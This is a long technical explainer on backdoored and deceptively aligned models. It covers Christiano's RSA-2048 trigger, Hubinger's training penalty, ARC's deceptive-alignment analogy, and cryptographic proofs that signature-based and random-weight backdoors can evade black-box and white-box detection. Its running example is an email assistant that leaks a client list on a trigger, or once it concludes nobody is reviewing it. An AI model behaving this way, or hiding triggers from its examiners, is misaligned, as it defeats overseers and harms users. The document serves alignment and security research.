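Finally, some triggers have never been proved to exist. A *hash function* converts any text into a random-looking string of bits with a fixed length, which is 512 bits for the function SHA-512. Suppose a model behaves badly on any input whose SHA-512 hash is all zeros. If the hashes behave like random strings, each input has a 2^−512 chance of being a trigger, and about 2^488 of the possible 1,000-bit inputs should be triggers. Such inputs almost certainly exist, but finding one would take about 2^512 attempts. A quantum computer would help much less than it would with factoring, because the best known general search method would still need about 2^256 steps. Such an input would almost certainly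 never appear in deployment unless someone found a serious flaw in SHA-512.

A proof of the Riemann hypothesis may not exist, but mathematicians are looking for one and would publish it as soon as they found it. This kind of trigger is therefore more worrying than the all-zero hash, even though there is less reason to believe it exists.

### Describing the input instead of producing it

Christiano's solution is to have the adversary describe an input on which the model behaves badly, which is easier than producing one. The description, such as "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048", is called a *pseudo-input*. An overseer then judges how the model would behave on an input that fits the description. An overseer who could follow the email assistant's computation might see that such an input would make it attach the client list, without having one to test.

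Christiano wants the overseer to look only for unacceptable behaviour, which is a lower standard than good performance. Honest mistakes and failures to do anything useful are acceptable. For example, an assistant that gives a client the wrong delivery date has performed badly but acceptably, whereas leaking the client list is unacceptable. He wants to define "acceptable" so that people could be happy with any model that always behaves acceptably and does well on average, without making the model much harder to train.

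He also sets two conditions for the descriptions. It must still be "easy enough" for the model never to behave unacceptably on any pseudo-input, and the adversary must be able to easily find a pseudo-input on which the model does, if one exists.

These conditions are hard to meet together. If the adversary may use any description, it can choose "inputs that would make the model want to kill everyone". This description assumes the bad behaviour, so even a good model would fail. But restricting the adversary to a narrow set of descriptions may leave it unable to describe the trigger. Christiano's approach allows "an input that contains X" but excludes descriptions that assume the model's response.

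### Hubinger's formal version

Hubinger turns the idea into a training penalty. His overseer is a more capable, "amplified" version of the model M, perhaps people working with copies of M. In the simplest version, the overseer names a pseudo-input on which M is particularly likely to behave unacceptably, then judges whether M does behave unacceptably on it. The penalty is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't.

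This treats all descriptions alike, although some are much more likely than others to fit a real input. Hubinger therefore replaces the yes-or-no answer with a product of two probabilities:

penalty = P(α(x)) × P(M behaves unacceptably on x, given α(x))

Here x is an input from the deployment distribution, α is the description the adversary chose, and the overseer estimates both probabilities. A far-fetched description now does little harm to a good model, so the rules about which descriptions to allow matter less.

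Suppose the overseer thinks there is a 1% chance that someone will publish the factors of RSA-2048 early in the assistant's deployment, and that one message in a million would then contain them. The first probability is 0.01 × 10^−6 = 10^−8. The deviating assistant is almost certain to leak the client list when it sees the factors, so the second probability is about 1, and the penalty is about 10^−8.

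The product is the probability that a message both fits the description and leads to unacceptable behaviour. If the overseer's estimates are right, it cannot exceed the total probability of unacceptable behaviour. The description "any message" would give the same penalty in this example, because the first probability would be 1 and the second 10^−8. The more specific description helps because it makes the second probability easier to judge. An overseer would struggle to see directly that the assistant leaks the list on one message in a hundred million, but might work out that it does so whenever it sees the factors.

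A penalty of 10^−8 would have almost no effect on training unless the engineers scaled it up to reflect the damage a leak would do. The average is also misleading. Over a billion messages, the expected number of leaks is ten, but there is a 99% chance of no leaks and a 1% chance of about a thousand. Calculations for independent trials do not apply, because a single publication raises the risk for every later message.

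The overseer has to estimate the second probability but can't sample any inputs that contain the factors. Hubinger gives two reasons this might still be possible. First, the overseer can ignore any property that M has no information about or can't test for, because such a property should not affect M's behavior. Second, the overseer is an amplified version of M, so it should have information about every property that M does.

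If M deviates, an overseer built from M may deviate too and approve behaviour it should reject. Hubinger suggests having an older version of the model, which the engineers still trust, search back through the saved copies of M to find where the unacceptable behaviour first appeared. The engineers would then retrain from just before that point. This works only if the older version can recognise the problem in a newer and more capable model.

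Estimating the first probability in the penalty requires a good understanding of how deployment differs from training, and Hubinger points out that this knowledge could help M choose when to misbehave. He thinks the overseer can be quite uncertain about most descriptions, as long as it can become confident that the overall risk is low.

A researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) describes a related plan. ARC hopes to monitor training and identify structure as the model acquires it, then use that structure and a description of the likely inputs to estimate the probability of catastrophic failure, without "so much as a single sample" of catastrophic behaviour. Engineers would then train the model to lower the estimate.

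### Objections to the example

People who use the RSA-2048 example mostly accept that it is contrived, but they regard it as an extreme case of a common problem. Some situations will arise in use that testers cannot recreate beforehand, such as the events of 2030 or the arrival of much more powerful computers. They hope a method that handles RSA-2048 will also handle these. That may be too optimistic, because the RSA trigger is very hard to produce but unusually easy to describe. "News that looks as though it comes from 2030" is much vaguer, and an overseer could easily misjudge how a model would respond to it. The example does show that searching for bad inputs cannot guarantee good behaviour on every input, but it gives no reason to think that ordinary training would produce a model that misbehaves only on such a trigger.

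Another objection is that a trigger that never occurs does no harm. This is correct, and Hubinger's penalty accounts for it through the first probability. For the all-zero hash, that probability is small enough that we can safely ignore the trigger. But Hubinger thinks someone will probably publish the factors of RSA-2048 at some point, and the falling estimates of the hardware needed to find them make this easier to believe.

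If that happened, engineers could put the factors into their own tests. This would protect models they had not yet released, but a deployed assistant might read the factors before anyone tested it. A filter would work better, but engineers could design one only if they already knew about the condition. The filter could check for the factors as easily as the model can, and hold back any message containing a divisor of RSA-2048 other than 1 and RSA-2048 itself. A message might still get through if it disguised the number in a way that the model could read and the filter could not.

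A more ambitious proposal is to edit the model. If an adversary could find the part of the network that checks for the factors, it could change the result from "no" to "yes" without factoring RSA-2048. The assistant would then attach the client list to an ordinary message.

One problem with this test is that a faithful model might fail it too. The model may need to predict what a dishonest colleague would write, and an edit could make it act on that prediction. The adversary could allow for this by permitting only small edits, on the theory that a deviating model is a small change away from openly bad behaviour and a faithful one is further away. But the deviating model's check for the factors could be *obfuscated*, meaning scrambled so that its purpose is hard to recognise, and there may be no single result to change. The adversary might then have to change much of the network to make it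 behave as if it had seen the factors. Comparing the network with a clean one would not solve this, because it is computationally hard in general to tell whether two circuits compute the same function.

Editing can also make a harmless model look dangerous. Suppose the assistant leaks the client list only if a message contains two even numbers whose product is RSA-2048. RSA-2048 is odd, so no such numbers exist and the assistant will never leak the list on its own. It would still do so if the adversary forced the check to succeed.

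The engineers could require the adversary to prove that an input meeting the condition exists. This is easy for the factors of RSA-2048, because mathematicians can prove that a number is not prime without finding its factors. The adversary could not show that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis exists, so a model with that trigger would pass even if someone published a proof the following year. Hubinger's penalty does not require a proof of existence, because the overseer only has to estimate how likely such an input is to arrive.

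## Backdoors that no amount of querying can reveal

An engineer with black-box access to the email assistant can send it any message and read the reply, instead of waiting for a trigger to turn up in a random sample. This makes many triggers, such as a 2030 date, much easier to find.

Querying helps much less when nobody can guess the trigger. There are about 5 × 10^28 strings of sixteen letters and digits, and trying them all at a billion per second would take about 1.5 trillion years. The replies don't show whether a guess is close, because the deviating assistant answers every wrong guess exactly as the faithful one would. Definitions from cryptography make it possible to state this difficulty as a theorem and prove it.

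### What it means for every test to fail

Suppose a test receives something drawn from either P or Q and answers 1 or 0. Its *advantage* is the difference between how often it answers 1 in the two cases:

advantage(A) = |Pr[A(Z) = 1 if Z comes from P] − Pr[A(Z) = 1 if Z comes from Q]|

A test has an advantage of 0 if it ignores its input and 1 if it is always right. If P and Q are equally likely, a test with advantage δ can identify the source correctly with probability 1/2 + δ/2. With unlimited computing power, the largest advantage a test can have is the total variation distance between P and Q.

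The exact definitions concern two sequences of distributions, Pₙ and Qₙ. The *security parameter* n could be the length of a secret key in bits. A quantity is *negligible* if, for every constant c, it is smaller than 1/n^c once n is large enough. For example, 2^−n is negligible and 1/n^10 is not.

The two sequences are *statistically indistinguishable* if every test has negligible advantage, however much computing power it uses. Equivalently, the total variation distance between Pₙ and Qₙ is negligible. The sequences are *computationally indistinguishable* if every probabilistic polynomial-time test has negligible advantage. Such a test may make random choices, but its running time must grow no faster than some fixed power of n.

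Both definitions describe what happens as n grows, so neither guarantees that a particular key length is secure. Engineers choose a key length by estimating how much time the best known attacks would take.

### Access, computing power and what the examiner compares

An examiner's prospects depend on both access and computing power:

| What the examiner has | Feasible computing | Unlimited computing |
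|---|---|---|
| n samples from the training distribution | The two models' records are at most np apart | Still at most np apart |
| Queries of the examiner's choice | A trigger that is hard enough to guess or compute stays hidden | Trying every possible message exposes any trigger |
| The full weights | Some deviations are visible and others stay hidden | The examiner can find every trigger, but perhaps not tell whether anyone planted it |

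The top row compares the input-output records of two fixed models. That comparison doesn't work for the other rows, because a fast test always exists for telling apart two fixed models that differ. A short program can send a message on which they differ and check the reply, and that program exists even if nobody knows which message to write into it.

Cryptographers avoid this problem by drawing the secret at random each time, so that no program written beforehand can contain it. They then compare the distribution of models that an honest training procedure produces with the distribution that a dishonest one produces. This standard does not strictly cover the RSA-2048 model, since a short program containing the two factors exists. A formal version would need a family of models, each with a new product of two random primes.

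The difference between the two comparisons becomes very large with unlimited computing power. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) studies a secret pattern that barely changes the network's output when added to any input. An examiner with unlimited computing power could find such a pattern by exhaustive search. But honestly trained networks of the same kind also contain such patterns, so finding one is little evidence that somebody planted it. The distance between the distributions of backdoored and honestly trained networks is small but not negligible, so the result does not meet the strict definition above.

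RSA-2048 shows how much the type of access can matter. Suppose an examiner with enough computing power to factor the number suspects that the email assistant has a backdoor triggered by its two factors. If the examiner has only the 10,000 exchanges, none of which contains the factors, the records fit both models equally well and the examiner can only guess. If the examiner can send the assistant a single message containing the factors, the reply will show whether the backdoor exists.

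### Honest training, dishonest training and a secret key

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a model to decide on loans. The bank can check the model's accuracy on customer records it held back. But the company could have built in a way to get any application approved by changing a few details, such as the last digits of the amount requested. It could then sell this service to applicants.

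Their definition of a backdoor involves three procedures, all of which must run in polynomial time:

- **Train** is the honest training procedure. It takes samples from the data distribution and returns a model, h.
- **Backdoor** is the dishonest one. It takes samples from the same distribution and returns a model, h̃, together with a secret *backdoor key*.
- **Activate** takes an ordinary input x and the key, and returns a slightly altered input x′ on which h̃ changes its answer.

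For a model that answers either +1 or −1, Activate must satisfy

distance(x, x′) ≤ γ and h̃(x′) = −h̃(x)

where γ limits the size of the change. The key holder can therefore turn ordinary inputs into triggers, whereas the email assistant's sixteen-character string is one fixed password.

A backdoor is undetectable relative to Train if, for any data distribution, the models from Backdoor are computationally indistinguishable from the models from Train. For *black-box undetectability*, the examiner may only query the model. Every polynomial-time examiner A must satisfy

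|Pr[A answers 1 when querying h] − Pr[A answers 1 when querying h̃]| ≤ a negligible quantity

where the probabilities include the random choices made in training. Goldwasser and colleagues also define a weaker form in which the examiner sees only averages over the data distribution, like the engineer who looked only at the mean loss.

If a backdoor is undetectable, its trigger probability p must be tiny on ordinary data. Otherwise the bank could draw fresh customer records, measure the model's accuracy and notice the difference. The definition of undetectability sets no lower limit on p.

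### A secret check that querying cannot find

Goldwasser and colleagues begin with a simple case, in which the altered model computes n yes-or-no facts about its input and compares them with n secret bits the trainer chose at random. The model deviates only if all n match, which has probability 2^−n for any given input.

Each failed query rules out one of the 2^n possible secrets. An examiner who sends q queries therefore finds a trigger with probability at most q/2^n, and extra computing power doesn't help unless it allows more queries. With 128 secret bits, an examiner who had sent a trillion queries a second since the Big Bang would have about a one-in-a-billion chance of having found a trigger.

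This check defeats querying without any unproved assumption. But anyone who read the weights could learn the secret bits and make triggers, and so could anyone who studied enough triggered inputs. The main theorem removes both weaknesses by replacing the secret bits with a digital signature.

### The signature theorem

A *digital signature scheme* uses a pair of keys. The owner of the secret signing key can sign a message, and anyone with the verification key, which may be public, can check whether a signature is valid for that message. Phones use such schemes to reject software updates that did not come from the manufacturer.

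A scheme is *strongly unforgeable* if no polynomial-time program without the signing key can produce a new valid pair of message and signature with more than negligible probability. This must hold even if the program can first obtain signatures on messages of its choice, as many as it has time to request.

The altered model in the theorem treats part of each input as a message and another part as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the model gives whatever answer the key holder specified in the input. Otherwise, it gives the original model's answer. In the email example, the signature might look like a long reference number at the foot of a message. It would be valid only for the text above it, so changing a word of that text would make the assistant behave normally again.

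Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, if strongly unforgeable signatures exist, such a backdoor exists for every training procedure and is black-box undetectable. They prove this by a *reduction* in which anyone who could detect the backdoor by querying could also forge signatures.

Suppose an examiner can tell the altered model from the original with advantage δ. The two models give the same answer to every query that lacks a valid signature, so their replies can differ only once the examiner sends a validly signed query. The examiner must therefore send such a query with probability at least δ.

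Suppose a forger has the verification key but not the signing key. The forger trains an ordinary model and adds the signature check, which requires only the verification key. The forger then lets the examiner query this model and checks the signature on every query. If one is valid, the forger has a signature that the owner of the signing key never made. This happens with probability at least δ. The whole procedure takes polynomial time, because both the training and the examiner do. If the signature scheme is secure, δ must therefore be negligible.

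For example, an examiner who was right 51% of the time would have an advantage of 2%. The forger would then succeed in at least one attempt in fifty, which is too often for the signature scheme to be considered secure.

The proof holds however the examiner chooses queries. The examiner could be a person, a search program or another AI model, and each query could depend on all the earlier replies. But the proof only covers examiners who learn nothing beyond the model's answers. Checking a signature takes some computation, so someone who timed the replies might notice a difference that the definition doesn't cover.

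### Why triggered inputs do not help to make new ones

Suppose the company that uses the assistant catches several messages that made it leak the client list. If the trigger were a fixed password, the company could compare the messages, find the string they share and add it to any other message to cause the leak again. A signature copied from one message won't work on a different one, because each signature is valid only for its own text.

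Goldwasser and colleagues call this property *non-replicability*. Their definition compares two attackers who both have the altered model, only one of whom can also request triggered versions of any inputs. The backdoor is non-replicable if, for every attacker who can make these requests, some attacker who can't is almost as good at producing a new pair of similar inputs that get different answers. The definition has to be comparative because neural networks often have such pairs, called *adversarial examples*, even without a backdoor, and an attacker might find some that are unrelated to it.

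In the proof, the attacker without triggered inputs makes some. This attacker generates a new pair of keys and puts the new verification key into a copy of the model. With the matching signing key, the attacker can easily make triggered inputs for the copy, and can therefore run the other attacker's method on it and answer all the method's requests. Except with negligible probability, any new triggered input the method produces cannot depend on a new valid signature, because that would be a forgery. It must exploit some other weakness, which the original altered model shares, so the genuine triggered inputs did not help the other attacker.

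The same property has legitimate uses. Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025), in *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, apply the signature construction to image classifiers and propose it as a watermark. A model's owner could give an auditor signed inputs that produce prearranged wrong answers, and nobody without the signing key could have made those inputs.

But a caught message is still evidence, because the company can send it again and see whether the assistant leaks the list again. Non-replicability prevents anyone without the key from making new triggers, but it doesn't hide triggers that somebody has recorded.

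### What the theorem needs

The theorem assumes that *one-way functions* exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and multiplying two large random primes is a likely example. Cryptographers have proved that if any one-way function exists, strongly unforgeable signatures exist too. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, and if P equalled NP, they would not.

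This assumption is much weaker than the hardness of factoring. A quantum computer that factored RSA-2048 would supply the trigger in Christiano's example and break signatures that rely on factoring, but not necessarily those that rely on *lattice problems*. These problems ask for short vectors in a regular, high-dimensional grid of points, and cryptographers have chosen them as a basis for encryption meant to withstand quantum computers.

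The inputs must also be large enough to hold a signature, as emails and photographs are. A loan model that takes the answers to twenty yes-or-no questions has only about a million possible inputs, so the bank could test all of them.

### Triggers with a key and triggers without one

Using queries to find a message on which the RSA model deviates would mean factoring RSA-2048, just as finding a differing input in the signature proof would mean forging a signature.

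The two models differ in who can produce the trigger. The malicious trainer has the signing key and can make as many triggers as needed. As far as anyone knows, nobody has the factors of RSA-2048, so the RSA model doesn't meet the 2022 definition of a backdoor, which requires a fast way of making triggers with a key. It would meet that part of the definition if someone had kept the two primes when RSA Laboratories generated the number.

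A key holder can leave a backdoor unused for years and then send one message at the most damaging moment, so past deployment is poor evidence of the risk. If the trigger is instead the factors of RSA-2048, the timing depends on progress in factoring, and the first person to publish the factors might not know that any model responds to them. Once published, the factors would let anyone trigger the backdoor, whereas a published signed message would only let others repeat that message.

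The useful precautions differ too. A key holder has to get an input to the model, so the company could reduce the risk by restricting who can write to the assistant. That would do little against factors published on the web. A filter that checks for them would work better.

Many keyless triggers, such as news from 2030, have no cryptographic protection, and no theorem shows that a tester can't imitate them well enough.

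### An internal agent that nobody designed

ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* compares a planted backdoor with a model that behaves well in training because it has reasoned about the training objective, but behaves badly when it finds clues that training is over. The main difference is that ordinary training produces this model without any adversary, so treating it as a backdoor means treating the training process itself as the adversary. ARC notes that an unconstrained adversary always wins, while any particular constraint may be unrealistic.

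The signature theorem therefore gives no reason to expect such an agent. It shows that a trainer who wants a hidden deviation can create one by deliberately inserting a signature check. There is no obvious reason for ordinary training to produce such a check, since it would never pass on the training data and so would not reduce the loss.

An agent that arose in this way would also have no outsider with a key to trigger it. ARC expects the trigger to depend on the model's own reasoning about its situation. For the email assistant, the trigger might be concluding that the messages come from real clients and that nobody is reviewing the replies. A tester can try to fake those conditions and might succeed. The proof that querying fails does not apply here, because the tester no longer has to forge a signature. It would apply if the agent waited for something as hard to produce as the factors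 of RSA-2048, but then the agent could not act until someone produced it.

The 2022 definition also compares models from a dishonest procedure with models from an honest one, whereas the engineers need to separate deviating models from faithful ones produced by the same procedure. Suppose honest training produced a deviating agent in one run out of a hundred. A test that perfectly recognised tampering would correctly pass that agent, because nobody tampered with it.

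The theorem shows that if one-way functions exist, no feasible method of querying can certify every possible model as faithful. The secret-bit check gives the same result for any feasible number of queries without that assumption. A method that works on naturally trained models must therefore rely on something about how they were trained. Engineers have some of this information because they can watch the whole training process, while the bank sees only the finished model. ARC suggests using this information, and points out that in its own theoretical construction, a defender with the attacker's secret key could easily detect the backdoor.

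### What the weights give away

White-box undetectability is strictly harder to achieve, because an examiner who has the weights can also run the model on any input. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) adds that this examiner also sees the training data. The signature theorem does not establish white-box undetectability. Goldwasser and colleagues say they do not try to hide the signature check from someone who reads the weights, and *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) describes the check as easy to find by inspection.

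The check might still be hard to notice in a large network. Goldwasser and colleagues show that a network four layers deep can verify certain lattice-based signatures, so the check can be added to a deep network without making it deeper. They suggest that such a check would look more like an ordinary trained network than a general-purpose check would, but they do not prove that it would go unnoticed. Their proofs of white-box undetectability are for different constructions, in narrower kinds of network.

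If the bank found the signature check, it would know that its loan model has a backdoor and could refuse the model or remove the check. But it still could not make an application that triggers the backdoor without forging a signature, because the weights contain only the verification key.

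## Backdoors that reading the weights does not reveal

An examiner who reads the weights can find a signature check. To hide a backdoor from this examiner too, a dishonest trainer needs weights that look just like honestly trained ones. This is easiest when the weights are supposed to be random.

### Random weights as a hiding place

In some networks, the trainer fills the first layer with random numbers and trains only the output layer. Each hidden unit then responds to a random mixture of the inputs, and the output layer combines the results. Both white-box constructions by Goldwasser and colleagues use networks with one such hidden layer. The dishonest trainer draws the random numbers from a distribution with a secret pattern in it, then trains the output layer honestly on the correct data.

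The pattern must let anyone who knows it change the model's answers, and telling the altered numbers from ordinary random ones must be infeasible for anyone else.

If the numbers are hidden in this sense, the whole model is too. Suppose an examiner could feasibly tell backdoored models from honest ones. Then anyone with a table of numbers of unknown origin could install it as a first layer, train the output layer and learn from the examiner's verdict where the numbers came from, so the numbers would not be hidden. The model remains hidden even when the examiner also sees the training data.

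The bank that outsources its loan model therefore can't protect itself by checking the training run alone. The company could give the bank a valid cryptographic proof that it ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data, and still plant a backdoor by tampering only with the random number generator. The bank would also need to supply the random numbers itself or make sure that they were honestly drawn.

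### Random Fourier features

The first construction uses *random Fourier features*, which are cosines of random mixtures of the inputs. For an input x made up of d numbers, the model's answer is

h(x) = sign( Σ wᵢ cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ)) )

Here gᵢ is a list of d random numbers drawn from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, and ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries in gᵢ and x. The bᵢ are random shifts, and the wᵢ are the trained output weights.

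Each cosine changes sign if ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ moves by a half plus any integer. If one change to the input did this to every feature, the sum would change sign, and so would the answer. The dishonest trainer draws the gᵢ so that a secret change has approximately this effect.

The drawn numbers must then be slightly too regular. Measured along the secret direction, they cluster around evenly spaced values instead of spreading out smoothly. Detecting such a regularity is the *continuous learning with errors* (CLWE) problem. It concerns pairs (y, z) in which y is a list of Gaussian random numbers and

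z = γ⟨y, s⟩ + e (mod 1)

where s is the secret direction, γ is a scale factor, e is a little random noise, and "mod 1" means keeping only the fractional part. The task is to tell such pairs from pairs in which z is simply a random number between 0 and 1. Anyone who knows s can compute γ⟨y, s⟩ and see that z nearly matches it. For anyone else, an earlier proof shows that a feasible method would also solve the hardest cases of the lattice problems used in quantum-resistant encryption.

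Unlike the signature construction, this backdoor is replicable. The key holder triggers it by adding the same secret change to every input, so a loan applicant who had paid for the service could recover the key by subtracting the original application from the altered one, then use it on any other application. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a natural training method can have a backdoor that is both non-replicable and hidden from someone who reads the weights.

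### Random ReLU networks

The second construction uses *ReLU* units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The model adds up the outputs of its hidden units and compares the total with a threshold. The random weights have variance 1 in every direction in an honest network, but in a backdoored one they have variance 1 + θ along a secret direction that involves only a few of the d inputs.

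The key holder triggers the backdoor by moving an input along the secret direction. This spreads the mixtures out more than it would in an honest network. Since a ReLU unit sets negative values to zero, a wider spread raises the average output and can push the total over the threshold.

Suppose a network has 1,000 inputs and 1,000 hidden units, and its weights have variance 1.5 instead of 1 along a secret direction that involves 30 inputs equally. Someone who knows the direction can easily detect the excess, because the sampling error is only about 0.045. Without knowing the direction, one could check the inputs one at a time, but the weights on each of the 30 inputs have only 1.7% too much variance, and the sampling error is 4.5%. Looking for the direction with the largest variance also fails, because a weight matrix of this size has a variance of about 4 along some direction by chance.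 Testing every set of 30 inputs would work in principle, but there are about 2 × 10^57 of them.

Detecting a direction like this is the *sparse PCA* problem (principal component analysis, or PCA, is a standard way of finding directions with high variance). The evidence that this is hard comes from the *planted clique* problem. In a network of n people, any two know each other with probability one half, except for a hidden group of k people who all know each other. Researchers believe that no feasible method can detect the group when k is well below √n, but a good enough test for sparse PCA could be used to detect it.

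This gives a weaker guarantee than the signature theorem does. As *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* points out, the examiner's advantage tends to zero as the network grows but need not be negligible in the cryptographic sense.

### An outsider who does better than the key holder

The 2022 definition requires that the key holder be able to change the model's answer with a small change to the input. It doesn't require that this be hard for everyone else, so an outsider might find adversarial examples that work just as well.

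It seems that someone without the key to the Fourier construction can efficiently produce stronger adversarial examples than the key does. Bogdanov and colleagues credit Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn with noticing this, but do not give the argument. In *Theory and AI Alignment*, Aaronson refers more generally to "technical issues" that Gunn, Christ and Neekon Vafa have pointed out in the 2022 paper, and thinks further work is needed to clarify the situation.

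The objection about strength doesn't affect the undetectability proof, which concerns only whether the altered weights look random, but it makes the backdoor much less important. If any applicant can find a small change that gets a loan approved, the bank has a bad model whoever trained it, and the company has no secret access to sell. Goldwasser and colleagues had argued that the key works with a change of size about d^ε, for some small ε, while natural adversarial examples require about √d. But the √d figure comes from general results about classifiers, and a particular network can be much more fragile. The reported objection concerns only the Fourier construction, so it doesn't show whether the ReLU network has the same weakness.

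Aaronson also describes a benign use for hidden triggers: developers could plant a shutdown phrase that even the model could not find by examining its own weights. He warns that a backdoor may be removable even if it is undetectable. For example, a model might train a successor that lacks it.

### Obfuscated networks and triggers that nobody can find

Two papers from 2024 extend the theory beyond networks with one hidden layer. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, by Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, uses *indistinguishability obfuscation*, a way of scrambling programs so that if two programs of the same size give the same output on every input, nobody can feasibly tell which one a scrambled version came from.

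Scrambling alone is not guaranteed to hide a signature check, because the guarantee covers only models that agree on every input, and a model with the check differs from one without it on validly signed inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues had noted that the guarantee was too weak to use on its own. Kalavasis and colleagues therefore combine scrambling with other cryptographic tools. They convert the network into a circuit of logic gates, embed the backdoor in the circuit and then convert the result back into a network.

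Cryptographers have based this kind of obfuscation on well-studied assumptions, but it is still far too slow for practical use. Bogdanov and colleagues also object that the honest models in this theorem must contain obfuscated circuits too. Otherwise, the presence of such a circuit would reveal the backdoor. A company could refuse an email assistant that contained an unexplained obfuscated circuit, since ordinary training is unlikely to produce one.

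Draguns, Gritsevskiy and colleagues aim for something weaker in *Unelicitable Backdoors via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits*. They put cryptographic checks into transformers, the type of network behind most language models, so that no feasible method can produce a trigger even with full access to the weights. But as *Backdoor Channels* notes, their construction doesn't fully hide the backdoor's presence. As with the RSA-2048 model, an examiner may therefore be able to see that the model checks for a trigger but be unable to produce one.

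### Backdoors in networks that have already been trained

Even the definition of undetectability is hard to apply to a network whose layers have all been trained. It compares backdoored weights with the distribution of weights that ordinary training produces, and nobody can write down that distribution.

Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, start with a trained image classifier and add Gaussian noise to some of the weights in its last layers. This noisy classifier is the honest reference for the comparison. The backdoored version has the same kind of noise plus extra variance along secret sparse directions. Even an examiner who has the original weights and subtracts them from either version is left with an instance of sparse PCA in each layer, so telling the two versions apart is as hard as that problem.

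*Backdoor Channels* objects that the reference, a version of the classifier with added noise, is neither the original model nor one that ordinary training would produce. Choudhary and colleagues defend the choice by arguing that the noise is too small to change the classifier's predictions, so the noisy version has no planted trigger and any sound detector must pass it. A detector that can't feasibly tell the backdoored version from the noisy one can then catch the backdoor only about as often as it wrongly rejects the noisy version.

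This defence works against a detector that has to judge every possible model correctly, but a company can be stricter. If a supplier claims to have delivered a well-known public network, the company can compare the file with the public copy and reject it if the weights differ. This would also reject the noisy version, but the company would lose little by rejecting it.

The experiments also show that a real network can be far from the theorem's limit. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of photographs, a ResNet-18 classifier was 86.8% accurate both before and after Choudhary and colleagues added noise, but their backdoored version averaged 78.3%. An examiner who knew what accuracy to expect could use this difference, although the theorem implies that every feasible test should fail once networks are large enough. The noisy and backdoored versions of a vision transformer scored 97.5% and 97.3%, so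 they would be much harder to tell apart.

*Backdoor Channels* instead strengthens a direction that the trained network already uses to separate two classes. The paper conjectures, but does not prove, that no practical test can detect this, because trained weights already contain many strong directions that look similar. It assumes that the examiner can't train clean models for comparison.

Its results suggest that a clean network may already have much of the weakness. One vision transformer classified altered images of cars as trucks 95% of the time with the backdoor and 91% without it. The backdoor mattered far more in other cases. For one pair of blood cell types, it raised the attack's success rate in a ResNet-18 from 19% to 96%.

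### A backdoor hidden even from unlimited computing power

All of these white-box constructions rely on limits to the examiner's computing power. In July 2026 Bogdanov and colleagues proved a result that does not, for networks that satisfy three constraints:

- The first layer is a fixed table of Gaussian random numbers that compresses n inputs into m random mixtures, where m is much smaller than n.
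- The remaining layers neither stretch nor shrink differences too much. A number β measures how unevenly they treat them.
- The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range, such as the brightness values 0 to 255 in a digital photograph.

Random compression is a standard technique because it roughly preserves the distances between inputs. The second constraint is more restrictive because it forbids any further compression. A network that ends by choosing among ten classes would probably violate it. The proof needs this constraint to ensure that two inputs with almost the same final output also had almost the same output from the first layer.

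The secret key is a pattern z of n entries, each +1 or −1, that the first layer almost cancels. If A is the table of random numbers, then

A(x + z) = Ax + Az ≈ Ax

so the network gives almost the same output for x and x + z, although the two inputs differ in every entry.

This backdoor maps distant inputs to nearly equal outputs, but it does not switch the model to bad behaviour. If such a network compared photographs of faces, the key holder could alter a picture substantially and it would still match the original. The key holder could not make the network do anything it doesn't already do for some unaltered input. A backdoor like this in the email assistant would not make it leak the client list in response to a harmless message.

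Almost every random table has patterns that it nearly cancels. There are 2^n patterns, and the first layer turns each one into m numbers. If each number has probability q of being close enough to zero, the expected count of suitable patterns is

2^n × q^m

which stays above one until q falls to 2^(−n/m). With n = 10,000 and m = 100, there should be patterns that change every mixture by less than 10^−27, whereas a typical pattern changes a mixture by about 100.

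The best known feasible methods for finding such a pattern get the changes down only to about 10 in this example, ignoring constants. A method that got them well below 1 would also solve lattice problems that cryptographers believe are infeasible. The dishonest trainer avoids the search by choosing the pattern first and drawing the table to fit it.

Bogdanov and colleagues measure how much this helps by a ratio called *backdoor strength*. It compares the smallest output difference that any feasible outsider can achieve with the largest difference that the key holder ever gets. A ratio above 1 means that the key is worth having, which they say the Fourier construction fails to achieve. They prove that, apart from constants and slowly growing factors, the strength is at least

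2^(n/m) / (β√(nm))

In the example this is about 10^27/β. The theorem assumes arithmetic precise enough to represent such tiny differences, but networks usually compute with seven significant digits or fewer, so rounding would hide most of this advantage.

### Why the weights look honest

Choosing the pattern first does change the distribution of tables slightly. A table that nearly cancels many patterns has more chances of being drawn than a table that nearly cancels few. If N(A) is the number of suitable patterns for table A, the dishonest trainer draws A with probability density

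honest density of A × N(A) / (average of N)

If N were the same for every table, the honest and dishonest distributions would be identical. Most of the proof shows that N varies very little. The total variation distance between honest and backdoored models, including all their weights, is therefore of order √(m/n), up to a logarithmic factor. In the example, √(m/n) is 0.1.

Bogdanov and colleagues also show that this bound is nearly the best possible by giving a simple test that comes close to it. The examiner adds up the squares of all the numbers in the table. In a backdoored table, the pattern nearly cancels, which lowers the expected total by about m. In the example, the total averages 1,000,000 for honest tables and about 999,900 for backdoored ones, with a standard deviation of about 1,400, so a single total would let the examiner guess correctly only about 51.4% of the time. An examiner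 who knew that a supplier had treated all its models the same way could combine the evidence across them, but would need about 2,200 models to reduce the error rate to 5% in each direction.

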